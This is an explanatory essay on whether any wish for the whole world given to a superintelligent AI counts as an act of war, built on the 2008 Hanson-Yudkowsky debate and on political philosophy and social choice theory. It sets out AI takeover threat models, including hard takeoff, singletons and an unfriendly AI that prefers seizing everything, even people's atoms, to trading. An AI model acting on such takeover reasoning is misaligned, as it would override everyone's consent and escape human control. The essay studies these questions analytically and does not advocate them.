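# Can any wish for the whole world, given to a superintelligent AI, avoid being an act of war against those who disagree?

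## Where the question comes from

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every task that matters for getting its way, including research, engineering, persuasion and strategy. Nobody has built one. Writers who take the prospect seriously have long argued about what goals it should have, mostly discussing goals that go wrong and less often goals that go right. A machine that improved conditions for the whole world would do so for people who never asked it to, some of whom would want a different outcome or want to decide for themselves. In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson told the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that many people would regard an attempt to build such a machine as an act of war against them. A reader then asked whether any wish for the whole world could avoid that description.

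Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 they shared a blog called Overcoming Bias, where they argued in alternating posts from 12 November to mid-December, and readers joined in the comments. The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

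Most of the debate was about speed. Hanson opened it with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance. He compared it to the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who published a plan for mutually improving computer tools in 1962 and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw further than almost anyone of his time, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with a few big insights will not get far ahead of everyone else.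 Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would escape this limit. The quarrel about war grew out of this disagreement, because only a project that can get far ahead could decide the future for everyone else.

### The terms

In a *hard takeoff*, one AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability too fast for others to catch up or respond. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. If people can build an AI more intelligent than they are, it will also be better than they are at designing AIs. It can then design a still better one, or rewrite parts of itself, and the improved version can do the same.

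The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An AI that had gone through a hard takeoff could become a singleton, and so could a world government. The term applies whether the agency rules harshly or hardly at all.

*Friendly AI*, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals lead it to reliably benefit humanity. Four days into the debate, Hanson used "unfriendly" for any innovation that lets one competitor severely dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that the word describes what a mind values and does, not how powerful it is. In his view, a mind that is more powerful than every other but neither kills people nor tells them what to do could be quite Friendly. Hanson reworded his sentence but still focused on the position one party would hold over everyone else, while Yudkowsky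 focused on what that party would do in that position.

A *global wish* is a goal given to a superintelligence that settles some condition for everyone, including people who had no part in choosing it. One example is the wish that nobody dies of ageing unless they choose to. It forces no one to live longer, and most people would probably welcome it. But it would also change inheritance, pensions, population size and how long a dictator can stay in office, in every country at once. A *rival* is a state, group or project that wants a different outcome, or wants to be the one who decides. A rival who wants to be the one who decides can have no objection to long life.

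### The exchange of 11 December 2008

On 9 December Hanson published a post contrasting two pictures of the future. In his own picture, competition keeps adding to what each generation inherits, and beliefs and values keep changing as it does. In the picture he ascribed to Yudkowsky, a team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and then does and makes whatever the team told it to love. He called this AI "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky commented that the post was not even a poor representation of his views. He also asked why Hanson was so calm about his own picture. If values drift until almost nobody shares yours, he argued, you would expect the resulting world to contain very little that you care about. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be.

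Two days later, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his views in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He deliberately left out the supporting arguments, since the two of them could hardly debate his reasons before they agreed on what those views were.

Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in its development an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and that its capability then increases enormously. He said his argument would work as well if this takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. In his default scenario, which ends badly, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that alters itself haphazardly. Its values may shift along the way, and once it is intelligent enough to protect them, they become permanently fixed in whatever state they have reached. He hoped instead for a Friendly AI, built with deep enough understanding that its values would survive a billion successive changes to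 its own code.

The items Hanson replied to concern whose values the AI should be given. Yudkowsky argued that programmers should have the AI work out what the human species as a whole would settle on after reflection, rather than load it with things they happen to think are good ideas, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The result would then replace the original program. He wrote that it "does not seem fair (or accurate)" to describe this as declaring total war on the rest of humanity, a phrase from earlier in the debate.

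He also called himself strongly individualistic, and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He guessed that a good superintelligence would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background, and finally disappear when nobody needed it. He thought Hanson's "God" could describe that arrangement only if the present fact that people age and die also counts as a God, and a malevolent one. But he held that he was not entitled to program even this modest vision into the machine, because it was only his.

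Hanson replied in the comments with an analogy about love. A man can love Suzy, or kind, pretty, funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, or whichever woman emerges from a judging process that an AI strategy has designed. The love is still his in every case, though he has less direct control over the choice each time. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's plan was the most indirect case, an AI that loves the choices of a process that considers the wants of many people. He allowed that this might well be a superior love, but it was still Yudkowsky's. Many of the people it placed under the AI's control would not be grateful and would see the attempt to build the AI as "an act of war against them".

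As written, the remark is a prediction of how people would see the project. Hanson did not say that they would be right, and he did not say in the comment what they would do about it. Yudkowsky disputed the remark in the same thread, arguing that trying to be fair to everyone is different in kind from trying to get one's own way.

Other readers then took it up. One, called Bambi, did not believe in a hard takeoff but thought Yudkowsky's intentions were correct if one accepted that premise. Bambi argued that if a hard takeoff is possible at all, human curiosity will eventually make it likely, and the resulting AI will have the power to do what it wants. Bambi therefore asked Hanson what he would choose if he got to decide what the AI wants.

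An unnamed commenter liked the challenge and hoped that Hanson would respond. The commenter added that Yudkowsky's proposal seemed to address Hanson's worry, since, as they understood it, the AI would destroy itself or do something similar if too many people objected too strongly. They guessed that Hanson might believe any "possible fully global wish, however subtle or benign," would be "tantamount to a declaration of war".

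That guess goes well beyond what Hanson wrote. He discussed one plan and the reaction many people would have to it. The commenter asked about every plan of global scope, including those nobody has thought of yet, and whether global scope itself makes a plan hostile. If it does, looking for a kinder or more neutral wish won't avoid the hostility. Otherwise, at least one wish should avoid it, and we should be able to say what that wish is.

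### The assumption behind it

In a post of 15 December, Yudkowsky put a version of Bambi's challenge to Hanson. He said they were both assuming a hard takeoff and builders with enough insight and precision to specify the AI's goals, though he would ordinarily expect the builders to fail at this. He argued that under these assumptions, the hard part is avoiding a takeover of the world. He then asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power.

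Hanson answered with a story in the style of Tolkien. A ring of power sits on a pedestal with a dozen people around it, and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. Hanson said he would grab it if he believed that no deal was possible, that somebody else was about to take it, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and might well kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and look for advice. When Yudkowsky pressed him on what he would advise someone else who held it, he recommended no sudden moves.

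In that exchange, Hanson named no wish that he considered inoffensive. He told Yudkowsky that his "act of war" remark was not meant to express dissatisfaction with the plan, and that he approved of somebody working on it. He objected only that the scenario would draw attention away from likelier ones if people overestimated its chances.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each doubted a different half of the assumption. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff but thought it extraordinarily difficult to give the AI the right goals, and that a single mistake could be fatal. Hanson doubted the takeoff. In a post of 10 December, he estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would predict. Yudkowsky replied that this misstated the schedule. He had in mind some number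 of years to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI acquired nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), and further growth after that.

The two met in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where Hanson gave his historical case. He counted three earlier events that each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster: whatever first set humans apart, then farming, then industry. The advantage of coming first shrank with each event. Early humans displaced nearly all their competitors. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from being an early home of the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the rest of a large economy and never ruled the world. A lone AI that outgrows everyone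 else would reverse this pattern. Hanson called this possibility "a small chance that's worth looking into".

Three cases are a small sample, and the oldest fits what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson explained the difference by saying that early humans had few ways to share technology with their competitors, whereas farmers and manufacturers could not stop others from copying them. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects resembled species more than trading economies, since each wrote its own code and took little from the others. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily the runners-up can copy the leader, and the AI projects of 2011 provided only weak evidence about that.

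The commenter's question matters even if nobody yet knows whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about speed. Several powerful groups now openly aim to build superintelligence, and each knows about the others. A lasting lead would be enough for one of them to settle matters for people who had no say, even if it took longer than a week to pull ahead. Rivals who believed that someone was about to gain such a lead would have to decide how to respond before they could know which view of speed was right.

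## The argument in steps, and what "war" means in it

Neither Hanson nor the unnamed commenter stated the steps that lead from a wish for the whole world to a declaration of war, so the five premises below are a reconstruction.

1. A global wish settles something for everyone.
2. Whatever it settles, someone objects.
3. Carrying it out takes a power that the objectors cannot resist.
4. Settling a matter by irresistible power, over people's objection, is hostile in the way war is.
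5. Those who foresee this have reason to fight first.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 is very likely true in a world of eight billion people, and it doesn't require anyone to have strange tastes. A government, for example, might welcome an end to ageing but object to a foreign company bringing it about.

Premise 3 looks weaker, but it holds for a wish that must come true whether or not everyone agrees, because something has to be able to overcome the objectors. The vaccination campaigns that wiped out smallpox settled a condition for everyone without irresistible power, but they depended on governments letting the vaccinators in. A large country could have kept the disease alive by refusing, and a wish that objectors can veto like that is really a proposal.

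Together these three premises imply that every global wish is imposed over somebody's objection, through a power that person cannot resist. Premise 4 adds the moral conclusion that the wish wrongs the objectors much as an attack would, and premise 5 adds the prediction that rivals would respond by fighting. The word "war" covers both claims, but either could be true without the other. A state might attack a project that would have wronged nobody, because it misread the project or wanted the AI for itself. Another state might suffer a serious wrong and do nothing, because it was too weak or noticed too late. Showing that a wish is fair therefore answers premise 4 but may not reduce the danger of a fight.

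John Locke defended something like both premises in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that anyone who tries to get another man into his absolute power without consent puts himself into a state of war with that man. He reasoned that someone who got me into his power could then use me as he pleased and destroy me when he felt like it, so I should treat the attempt as a threat to my life. Locke concluded that a man may kill a robber who has not hurt him and has shown no wish to, whatever the robber claims to intend, because someone who would take my liberty by force gives me no reason to think he would stop there.

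Locke's robber can change his mind, but a superintelligence might have a fixed goal that left people alone. If the objectors could verify this, they would no longer have Locke's reason to expect the worst. Otherwise, his reasoning would apply in full. Locke also thought it mattered whether the parties had a common judge. Once the violence is over, members of the same society can take their quarrel to court, but people with no authority above them remain at war until the aggressor offers peace and makes amends. States have no court that could reliably stop one of them from building a superintelligence. After a successful takeover, the superintelligence itself would be the strongest power left to appeal to.

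### Three meanings of "act of war"

International law focuses on force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) covers the use of armed force by one state against another and lists examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, to which the Security Council may add. Under Article 5 of the definition, no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression, so a state that invaded its neighbours to cure them of ageing would still be an aggressor.

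The definition applies to states, so it would cover a private AI company only through a government, for example one that sent armed groups abroad or was substantially involved in sending them. The General Assembly meant it as guidance for the Security Council, but the Council has rarely if ever used it that way, according to the legal notes on the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*. The International Court of Justice has referred to it, however.

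People also use "war" for a conflict in which everything is at stake and the sides see no room for cooperation, whatever weapons they use. Hanson's "total war" is a war in this sense. Sometimes an act of war is whatever the other side treats as one. Hanson's remark of 11 December fits this use, since he was predicting how Yudkowsky's project would look to many people. Whether an ordinary case counts as war depends on which of the three meanings one uses.

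A supermarket chain might undercut a family grocer until he goes bankrupt. No state has used armed force, so legally this is far from war. The grocer may lose everything he has worked for, but he keeps his life, his vote and his legal rights, and he can look for another job. If he burned down the supermarket anyway, he would be treating the competition as war. But his reaction alone can't show that the chain wronged him, since it would have treated a calmer rival the same way.

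A blockade, by contrast, can be an act of war in law without being a total war or leading to any fighting. Closing another country's ports with a navy is on the General Assembly's list of acts of aggression, even if no ship fires and nobody has declared war. A month-long blockade over fishing rights leaves the country intact, while one that keeps out food until the government surrenders may threaten everything its people have. In either case the government may fight, or it may give in on the first day.

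Now suppose a state builds a missile shield on its own territory that can stop anything its rival could launch. Building it is not a use of force and hurts nobody. But the rival's ability to hit back may have kept the builder from attacking. Once the shield works, the rival's safety depends on the builder's restraint. Whether everything is at stake depends on what the builder does afterwards, which the rival can only guess. The rival might reasonably treat the construction as preparation for war and attack while it still can.

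An attempt to build a benign superintelligence most closely resembles the shield. Its builders use no force while building it and may mean well, but success would leave everyone else unable to resist. If "war" has its legal meaning, premise 4 is false as a general claim, because a superintelligence might fulfil a wish without armed force. If it ended ageing by offering a cheap treatment that dictators could not keep out, it would not have attacked anyone. If a state first used it to disable another country's army, that would be much closer to aggression.

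If "war" means that everything is at stake, premise 4 depends on whether we measure the stakes by the wish or by the power behind it. The wish to end ageing leaves most of life undecided, but a machine able to impose it against all resistance could decide the rest too. Premise 4 will therefore seem obvious to people unless they trust the machine to stop at the wish, in which case they will find it exaggerated.

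If an act of war is whatever the other side treats as one, premise 4 loses its moral content. It then describes only how the objectors see the wish, and premise 5 covers what they will do about it.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over the word "war" twelve days before the "act of war" remark. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that was the first to run researchers as software on chips, with a one-day lead. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, he thought, the software researchers might speed themselves up to a million times human speed within a couple of hours. The state could publish its methods so everyone could join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back methods of its own. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave a firm in that position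 in private hands. He added that a state with a lead and loyal software workers could disarm the world's dictatorships.

Hanson answered on 29 November 2008 with a post called "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that new technology usually makes the world richer, but some people gain more than others and some lose, so anyone can frame a new technology as a conflict. Anyone can also frame a conflict as a total war, by supposing that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that whatever one side gains the other loses. He argued that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", because a group that believes it is in one will refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent or luxury, and put everything it has into growing and fighting.

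He added that most of such a war could pass without shooting. The best strategy may be to grow quietly and convert the gains into military power only for a final attack. This makes the belief hard to disprove, because a rival peacefully getting richer looks much like one preparing that attack.

Hanson's main example was brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain. If scanning and modelling are ready before computers become cheap, emulated workers will gradually replace human ones as hardware costs fall. But if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when computers already cost far less than human wages, it would suddenly become enormously rich. It could seek profits for its shareholders and come to depend on other firms, as companies normally do, or it could see itself in a total war and use its breakthrough to gain an overwhelming military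 advantage. If others had good enough reason to expect the hostile choice, they might have to treat the technology as war too.

He therefore asked people to be careful how they talked about total war, because careless discussion could persuade others that the speaker intended one. He also thought we have a bias towards seeing races where there are none, and pointed to the many wasteful government projects whose backers had insisted that their region must win some technological race. He wrote that governments overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting somebody else lead. Anyone who claimed that AI was different would need an argument beyond the fact that it is a big change from which some could gain a lot.

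Yudkowsky replied that he called the scenario "winner take all" and would never have dreamed of calling it a total tech war. He thought the second phrase could provoke violence and was inaccurate, since a winner-take-all scenario doesn't imply any military conflict. Hanson retorted that if everything is at stake, winner take all is total war, and it makes no difference whether the winners shoot you or starve you. Conquest and blockades support him here. A country can be conquered without a battle, and the law counts the closing of ports as aggression even if hunger causes all the deaths.

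Yudkowsky answered the retort the next day in a post that also defended singletons. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to leave one local party with the option of becoming a singleton. The definition doesn't specify whether the party takes the option or how it treats people afterwards. Hanson had assumed a winner who leaves the losers with nothing, but the definition also covers a winner who feeds everybody and then leaves them alone, which for the losers is very different from being shot. The retort shows that the absence of combat isn't enough to make a takeover peaceful, but it doesn't show that a benign takeover is a total war.

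Hanson granted that the builders might seek as large a coalition as possible, that their AI might not favour them, and that other projects might have forced them to act. But telling the world that you are building an AI which will take over still sounded to him like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". Yudkowsky answered by going through Hanson's own definition. He agreed that he regarded surrender to the world as unacceptable, but said that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to a supermarket, liked both dissent and luxury, and was not putting all his resources into fighting anyone. He added that in a total war you should at some point stab somebody in the throat, which the Friendly AI project had not done.

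Yudkowsky was describing how the builders behave, while Hanson was describing the position everyone else would end up in. Hanson gave the example of a man who steps on an ant without trying very hard. We might not call that total war, but an ant that understood what was happening might. He then said that he cared little about the word and that his key point was the practical risk. A man who shows that he means to squash the ant, and badly underestimates what it can do in return, could get hurt. In the same way, if new AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce such a plan could cause serious and needless conflict.

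This supports premise 5 while premise 3 is not yet true. Fighting an irresistible power is pointless, so rivals have reason to fight only while they might still win. The most dangerous period would be after a project has convinced others that it will succeed but before it has done so. There are models of how states behave in such periods.

Even then, rivals have choices other than fighting. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do if a winner-take-all scenario were real, Hanson first said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to make himself or those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky complained that this merely restated the assumption. He thought someone who came to believe in sudden large leaps in ability would ask how to avoid a total war, and might, for instance, favour regulations to slow AI down. Hanson later commented that, under Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might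 well join his coalition. So besides the prospect of a takeover, Premise 5 requires that the rivals prefer fighting to whatever they could get by joining, bargaining or giving in.

### Smooth, steep and cliff

Hanson claimed that belief in a total war is self-fulfilling. If that held everywhere, people could hope to avoid such a war by thinking and talking differently. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology, and he distinguished three regimes.

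If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if the participants keep their discoveries to themselves. A group that expects a single winner may waste a great deal of money hoarding its discoveries to try to dominate the rest, but it will fail.

If progress is steep, the outcome depends on whether projects share their work. Suppose two projects start level and keep their work secret, and one doubles its ability every year while the other takes eighteen months. After ten years the faster project is about ten times ahead, and its lead keeps growing. If they share, each can use the other's improvements, and the leader controls only a small part of the total progress. Expectations about sharing can be self-fulfilling. A project that expects the others to hoard has reason to hoard as well, and then one project pulls ahead. If all of them expect sharing and act on it, none can dominate.

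In the remaining regime, the technology has upward cliffs or is naturally hard to share. Even if the participants honestly share everything they know, one of them may then make a discovery that lets it take over the world. A participant might also leave the sharing agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and add private discoveries until it can take over. The cliff exists whether the participants' expectations are friendly or hostile. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology was steep and argued that AI had cliffs. He mentioned possible remedies, such as binding agreements that the parties enforce by inspecting each other's source code or by constant monitoring, but these would have to be in place before anyone reached the cliff.

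Yudkowsky concluded that only the steep regime allows self-fulfilling prophecies. This is right if the prophecy is that one party will end up dominating the rest, but less convincing if it is that there will be a fight. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to make a sudden leap in capability could bomb the rival's laboratories even if progress is smooth. Hanson's warning about careless talk therefore still applies to some extent in all three regimes.

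### Ten against a thousand

Yudkowsky used a small table of payoffs to explain why he expected some AIs to take over. He imagined an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, for example because it alone has nanotechnology. It can share its technology and trade, which is worth 10 utilons to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. Utilons measure how much the AI gets of whatever it values. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible could trade with people for some metal, but it could make more paperclips by using all the matter within reach, including the atoms in people's bodies, so it would prefer to take over even if it didn't hate anyone.

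The figures are illustrative and assume that a takeover would succeed, but the conclusion holds even if success is far from certain. If the chance of success is *p* and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, an attempt is worth 1,000 × *p* on average, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is above one in a hundred. Trade would be the AI's better choice only if other parties were almost certain to defeat it.

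Hanson agreed that an "unfriendly" AI would of course fight instead of trading if the word meant that it saw itself in a total war, but he said that Yudkowsky had not yet defined it. In a post the next day, Yudkowsky specified that the payoffs describe a superintelligence that doesn't share anything like human morality and has not already bound itself by some treaty. He contrasted it with other possible minds that, given the same option, would not kill people, starve them, reprogram them or tell them how to live.

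The 10 and the 1,000 are therefore not evidence against a benign wish as such. An AI that cares about what happens to people would consider seizing everything and using up their atoms a terrible outcome, so its second number would be far below its first. But a rival cannot see these numbers from outside. It may be able to tell that a project is close to being able to take over. Unless it can also inspect the AI's goals and understand them, it has to guess whether it faces the paperclip maker or a benign AI.

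## Why a benefit to everyone can still be imposed on someone

A person can be made better off without having agreed to it, whether she is better off by her own standards or only by someone else's. According to premise 2, somebody objects to whatever a global wish settles. A builder could try to avoid such objections by choosing a wish that leaves everyone better off, since people seldom object to gains, but the benefit wouldn't show that everyone had agreed.

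Suppose a superintelligence makes food so cheap that farming no longer pays, and gives each farmer twice her old income. Measured by income, every farmer gains. But one farmer loved the work and would not have given it up for that amount, so by her own standards she has lost. Her neighbour hated getting up at five and is delighted to stop. Nobody asked either of them, so the superintelligence imposed the change on him as much as on her, even though he likes the result.

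Premise 1, that a global wish settles something for everyone, therefore holds however large the benefit is. Settling a matter for people without their consent is an imposition even if they gain by it. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient acts without consent, and most patients are grateful when they wake up. But if the patient had been awake and refused, the surgeon could not have operated just because she expected the patient to be grateful later.

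In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang sets out two positions on whether a person's own good can justify interfering with them. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. The economist John Harsanyi allowed some interference for a person's own good, provided that the person's own preferences remain the final test. He separated the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on mistakes, from the "true" preferences they would have with all the facts and careful reasoning. Yudkowsky's proposal takes this idea much further. Mill's view requires the builder to get the farmer's agreement, but acting without it might be acceptable on Harsanyi's view if the builder is right about her true preferences.

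### When nobody loses

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party strictly better off and nobody worse off (CORE Econ, *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*). "Better" can refer either to what people prefer beforehand or to how satisfied they are afterwards, as the economist Anthony de Jasay notes in *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* The two can differ, since people sometimes vote against a change and later enjoy it. Premise 2 is about objections, so this section uses the preference sense, in which a change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody would rather go without it.

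A single person can then rule out every possible change:

1. Ann prefers the world as it is to every alternative.
2. Any change would lead to one of those alternatives, so Ann disprefers it, and it is not a Pareto improvement.

The example works only if Ann is unusual. Most people who like things as they are would accept a change if they were offered enough in return, and a rich enough machine could offer it. Ann must want the present world for its own sake, so strongly that nothing added to the change could make up for losing it. A monk who believes that God ordained the present order might feel this way.

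People like Ann can be extremely rare, though, because the proof needs only one. If one person in a billion thought this way, and each came to the view independently, a world of eight billion would have eight of them on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in three thousand. Convictions are not really independent, because they spread from person to person, but a sect with one surviving member would be enough.

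The proof also assumes that Ann could otherwise keep the world she has. In Yudkowsky's default scenario she can't, because somebody builds an AI with haphazard values and it takes over. Ann might prefer almost any benign wish to that outcome. Builders who rely on this comparison have to persuade her that she can't keep the present world, and she may suspect that they are the reason she can't.

### Preferences that a universal benefit cannot satisfy

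Someone can also dislike a change that doesn't affect his own life, because he cares how other people live. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference *personal* if it concerns the goods and opportunities a person will have himself, and *external* if it concerns those that go to others. His example was a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. External preferences don't have to be malicious. As Chang explains, Dworkin also included moral disapproval of other people's sex lives, and the extra sympathy people feel for those most like themselves.

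A wish that made everyone rich and free would disappoint many people with preferences of this kind, because it would enrich neighbours they look down on and free daughters they would rather keep at home.

Dworkin thought that a calculation of social welfare should leave out external preferences, because otherwise how well a person does would depend partly on how much other people respect him or his way of life. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a large, prejudiced majority finds very disagreeable. Adding up everybody's feelings might well favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, answered that no real persecutors have desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But Chang points out that however weak the persecutors' desires are, they outweigh that suffering in total if there are enough persecutors for each victim.

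Leaving out external preferences has its own difficulty. Dworkin called including them double counting, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that excluding them looked more like undercounting, since it ignored part of what some people want. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question. He defends the exclusion by arguing instead that we add up preferences because everybody deserves equal concern, and that a preference for someone else to do badly conflicts with that reason. He would still count people's moral views where they govern their own lives, as when an ascetic consumes little so that others can have more.

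If Chang is right, a builder may disregard the bigot's objection when asking whether a wish wrongs anyone. That helps answer the moral claim in premise 4, but not the prediction of a fight in premise 5, because the bigot still objects and may have the means to fight.

Other people object because they care about rank. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's. Even if every household got a bigger house, only a tenth of households could live in the biggest tenth of houses. Military power is largely positional too, because the safety an army gives a country depends on the armies it might face.

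Suppose a wish doubles everyone's wealth in a world of two states but leaves their arsenals unchanged. Northland is poor but heavily armed, and its government cares only about its share of world power. Southland is rich and unarmed, and its government cares only about the country's wealth. Each state's power equals its wealth plus its arsenal.

| | Northland's power | Southland's power | Northland's share |
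|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wish | 10 wealth + 30 arsenal = 40 | 60 wealth | 40% |
| Everyone's wealth doubles | 20 wealth + 30 arsenal = 50 | 120 wealth | 29% |
| Northland's wealth grows fivefold, Southland's doubles | 50 wealth + 30 arsenal = 80 | 120 wealth | 40% |

After the doubling, every citizen of Northland is twice as rich, but its government has lost more than a quarter of its share of power, which is all it cares about. This happens because power depends on the arsenal as well as on wealth. If power depended on wealth alone, doubling would leave both shares unchanged, Northland's government would be indifferent, and the wish would be a Pareto improvement.

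The builder could fix the problem by making Northland five times as rich, as in the last row. That restores its 40 per cent, while Southland still doubles its wealth and keeps its 60 per cent. But if Southland's government also cared only about its share, any wish that shifted the shares at all would have an opponent, because whatever share one state gained the other would lose. The builder would have to transform the world while keeping every state's share exactly as it was.

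The table also leaves out the superintelligence, which would presumably have power of its own if it could double the world's wealth. If its power were 1,000 on this scale, Northland's share after the doubling would fall to about 4 per cent and Southland's to about 10 per cent.

A government might resent that simply because it wanted to run its own country, even if it didn't care about outranking anyone. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines in the years before its independence from the United States, said he would rather see the country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. He reasoned that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own.

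A preference about who decides is harder to satisfy than one about wealth or even rank, because better decisions don't satisfy it. An American administration could have built more schools and hospitals, and Quezon would still have wanted it to leave. He might have minded less if Filipinos had been able to dismiss it. A builder could try to respect such preferences with a wish that only adds to people's options, but the builder would still choose which options to add.

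### The prude, the lewd and the book

Someone objects to each of the preferences described so far. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found a difficulty that can arise even when everybody prefers the same change. He began with private matters, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen thought society should leave these to you, even if a "nosey" majority would like you to choose differently.

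His example has two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. They rank the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would rather Prude had to read it.

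Now imagine a planner who has to rank the three outcomes for this small society. The planner accepts that each man has the final say over whether he himself reads the book, and also that if both men prefer one outcome to another, it ranks higher. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, these rules lead in a circle:

1. "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because this is Lewd's choice and he wants to read it.
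2. "Nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", because this is Prude's choice and he doesn't want to.
3. "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", because both men prefer it.

Whichever outcome the planner picks, another one ranks above it.

Sen's theorem applies beyond this book to any method of ranking outcomes that has to work for all possible preferences. If the method follows unanimous preferences and gives each of at least two people the final say over a pair of outcomes, some set of preferences will make its ranking circular. The book example shows how this happens when the two pairs overlap, since "nobody reads it" belongs to both.

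Suppose instead that the pairs don't overlap, so that one person has the final say between *a* and *b* and another between *c* and *d*. Let the first rank the outcomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, from best to worst, and the second *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Both prefer *d* to *a* and *b* to *c*, and suppose everyone else does too. The first person's choice puts *a* above *b*, and the second's puts *c* above *d*. Together with the shared preferences, this ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, *c* above *d*, and *d* above *a*, which is a contradiction. If the two people had the final say over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to produce a contradiction.

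An AI instructed both to bring about whatever everyone prefers and to leave private choices to the people concerned would therefore sometimes be unable to do both. If it put unanimous preferences first, it would give Prude the book and make sure he read it, because both men prefer this to Lewd's reading it. But Prude has not agreed to read anything, and he would put the book down if the choice were left to him. So a change can be a Pareto improvement by everyone's own preferences and still override someone's choice about his own life.

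Sen concluded that the unanimity rule should sometimes give way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a different solution, letting people trade their rights away. Prude could sign a contract promising to read the book if Lewd promises not to. They would reach the outcome they both prefer, and each would have consented to his part in it.

Sen replies that Lewd would have trouble making sure Prude read the book. A superintelligence could monitor Prude's reading, though few liberals would welcome the surveillance. Sen also thinks either man might refuse to sign because he believes in minding his own business, even if the trade would make both of them happier. Chang answers that a man who refuses has shown that he doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so the preference was never unanimous. Sen can preserve the conflict by defining benefit as happiness instead of choice, but Chang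 thinks it would be illiberal to impose happiness on a man who has refused it.

Prude and Lewd can find out whether they agree on a trade by offering it to each other. If a machine carrying out a benign wish calculates that both would be happier and then moves the book, it has skipped that step, even if its calculation is correct.

Another way out is to restrict the theorem to people with tolerant preferences, who don't mind what others read, so that the circle cannot arise. But a builder has to deal with people as they are, and using the wish to make everyone more tolerant would decide one more thing for them without their consent.

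### Smallpox, polio and longer lives

Campaigns against disease are probably the closest anyone has come to fulfilling a benign wish for the whole world. The World Health Assembly certified the eradication of smallpox in 1980, and no country had gone to war to stop it. Governments had let the vaccinators in, but some of the people they vaccinated may not have agreed.

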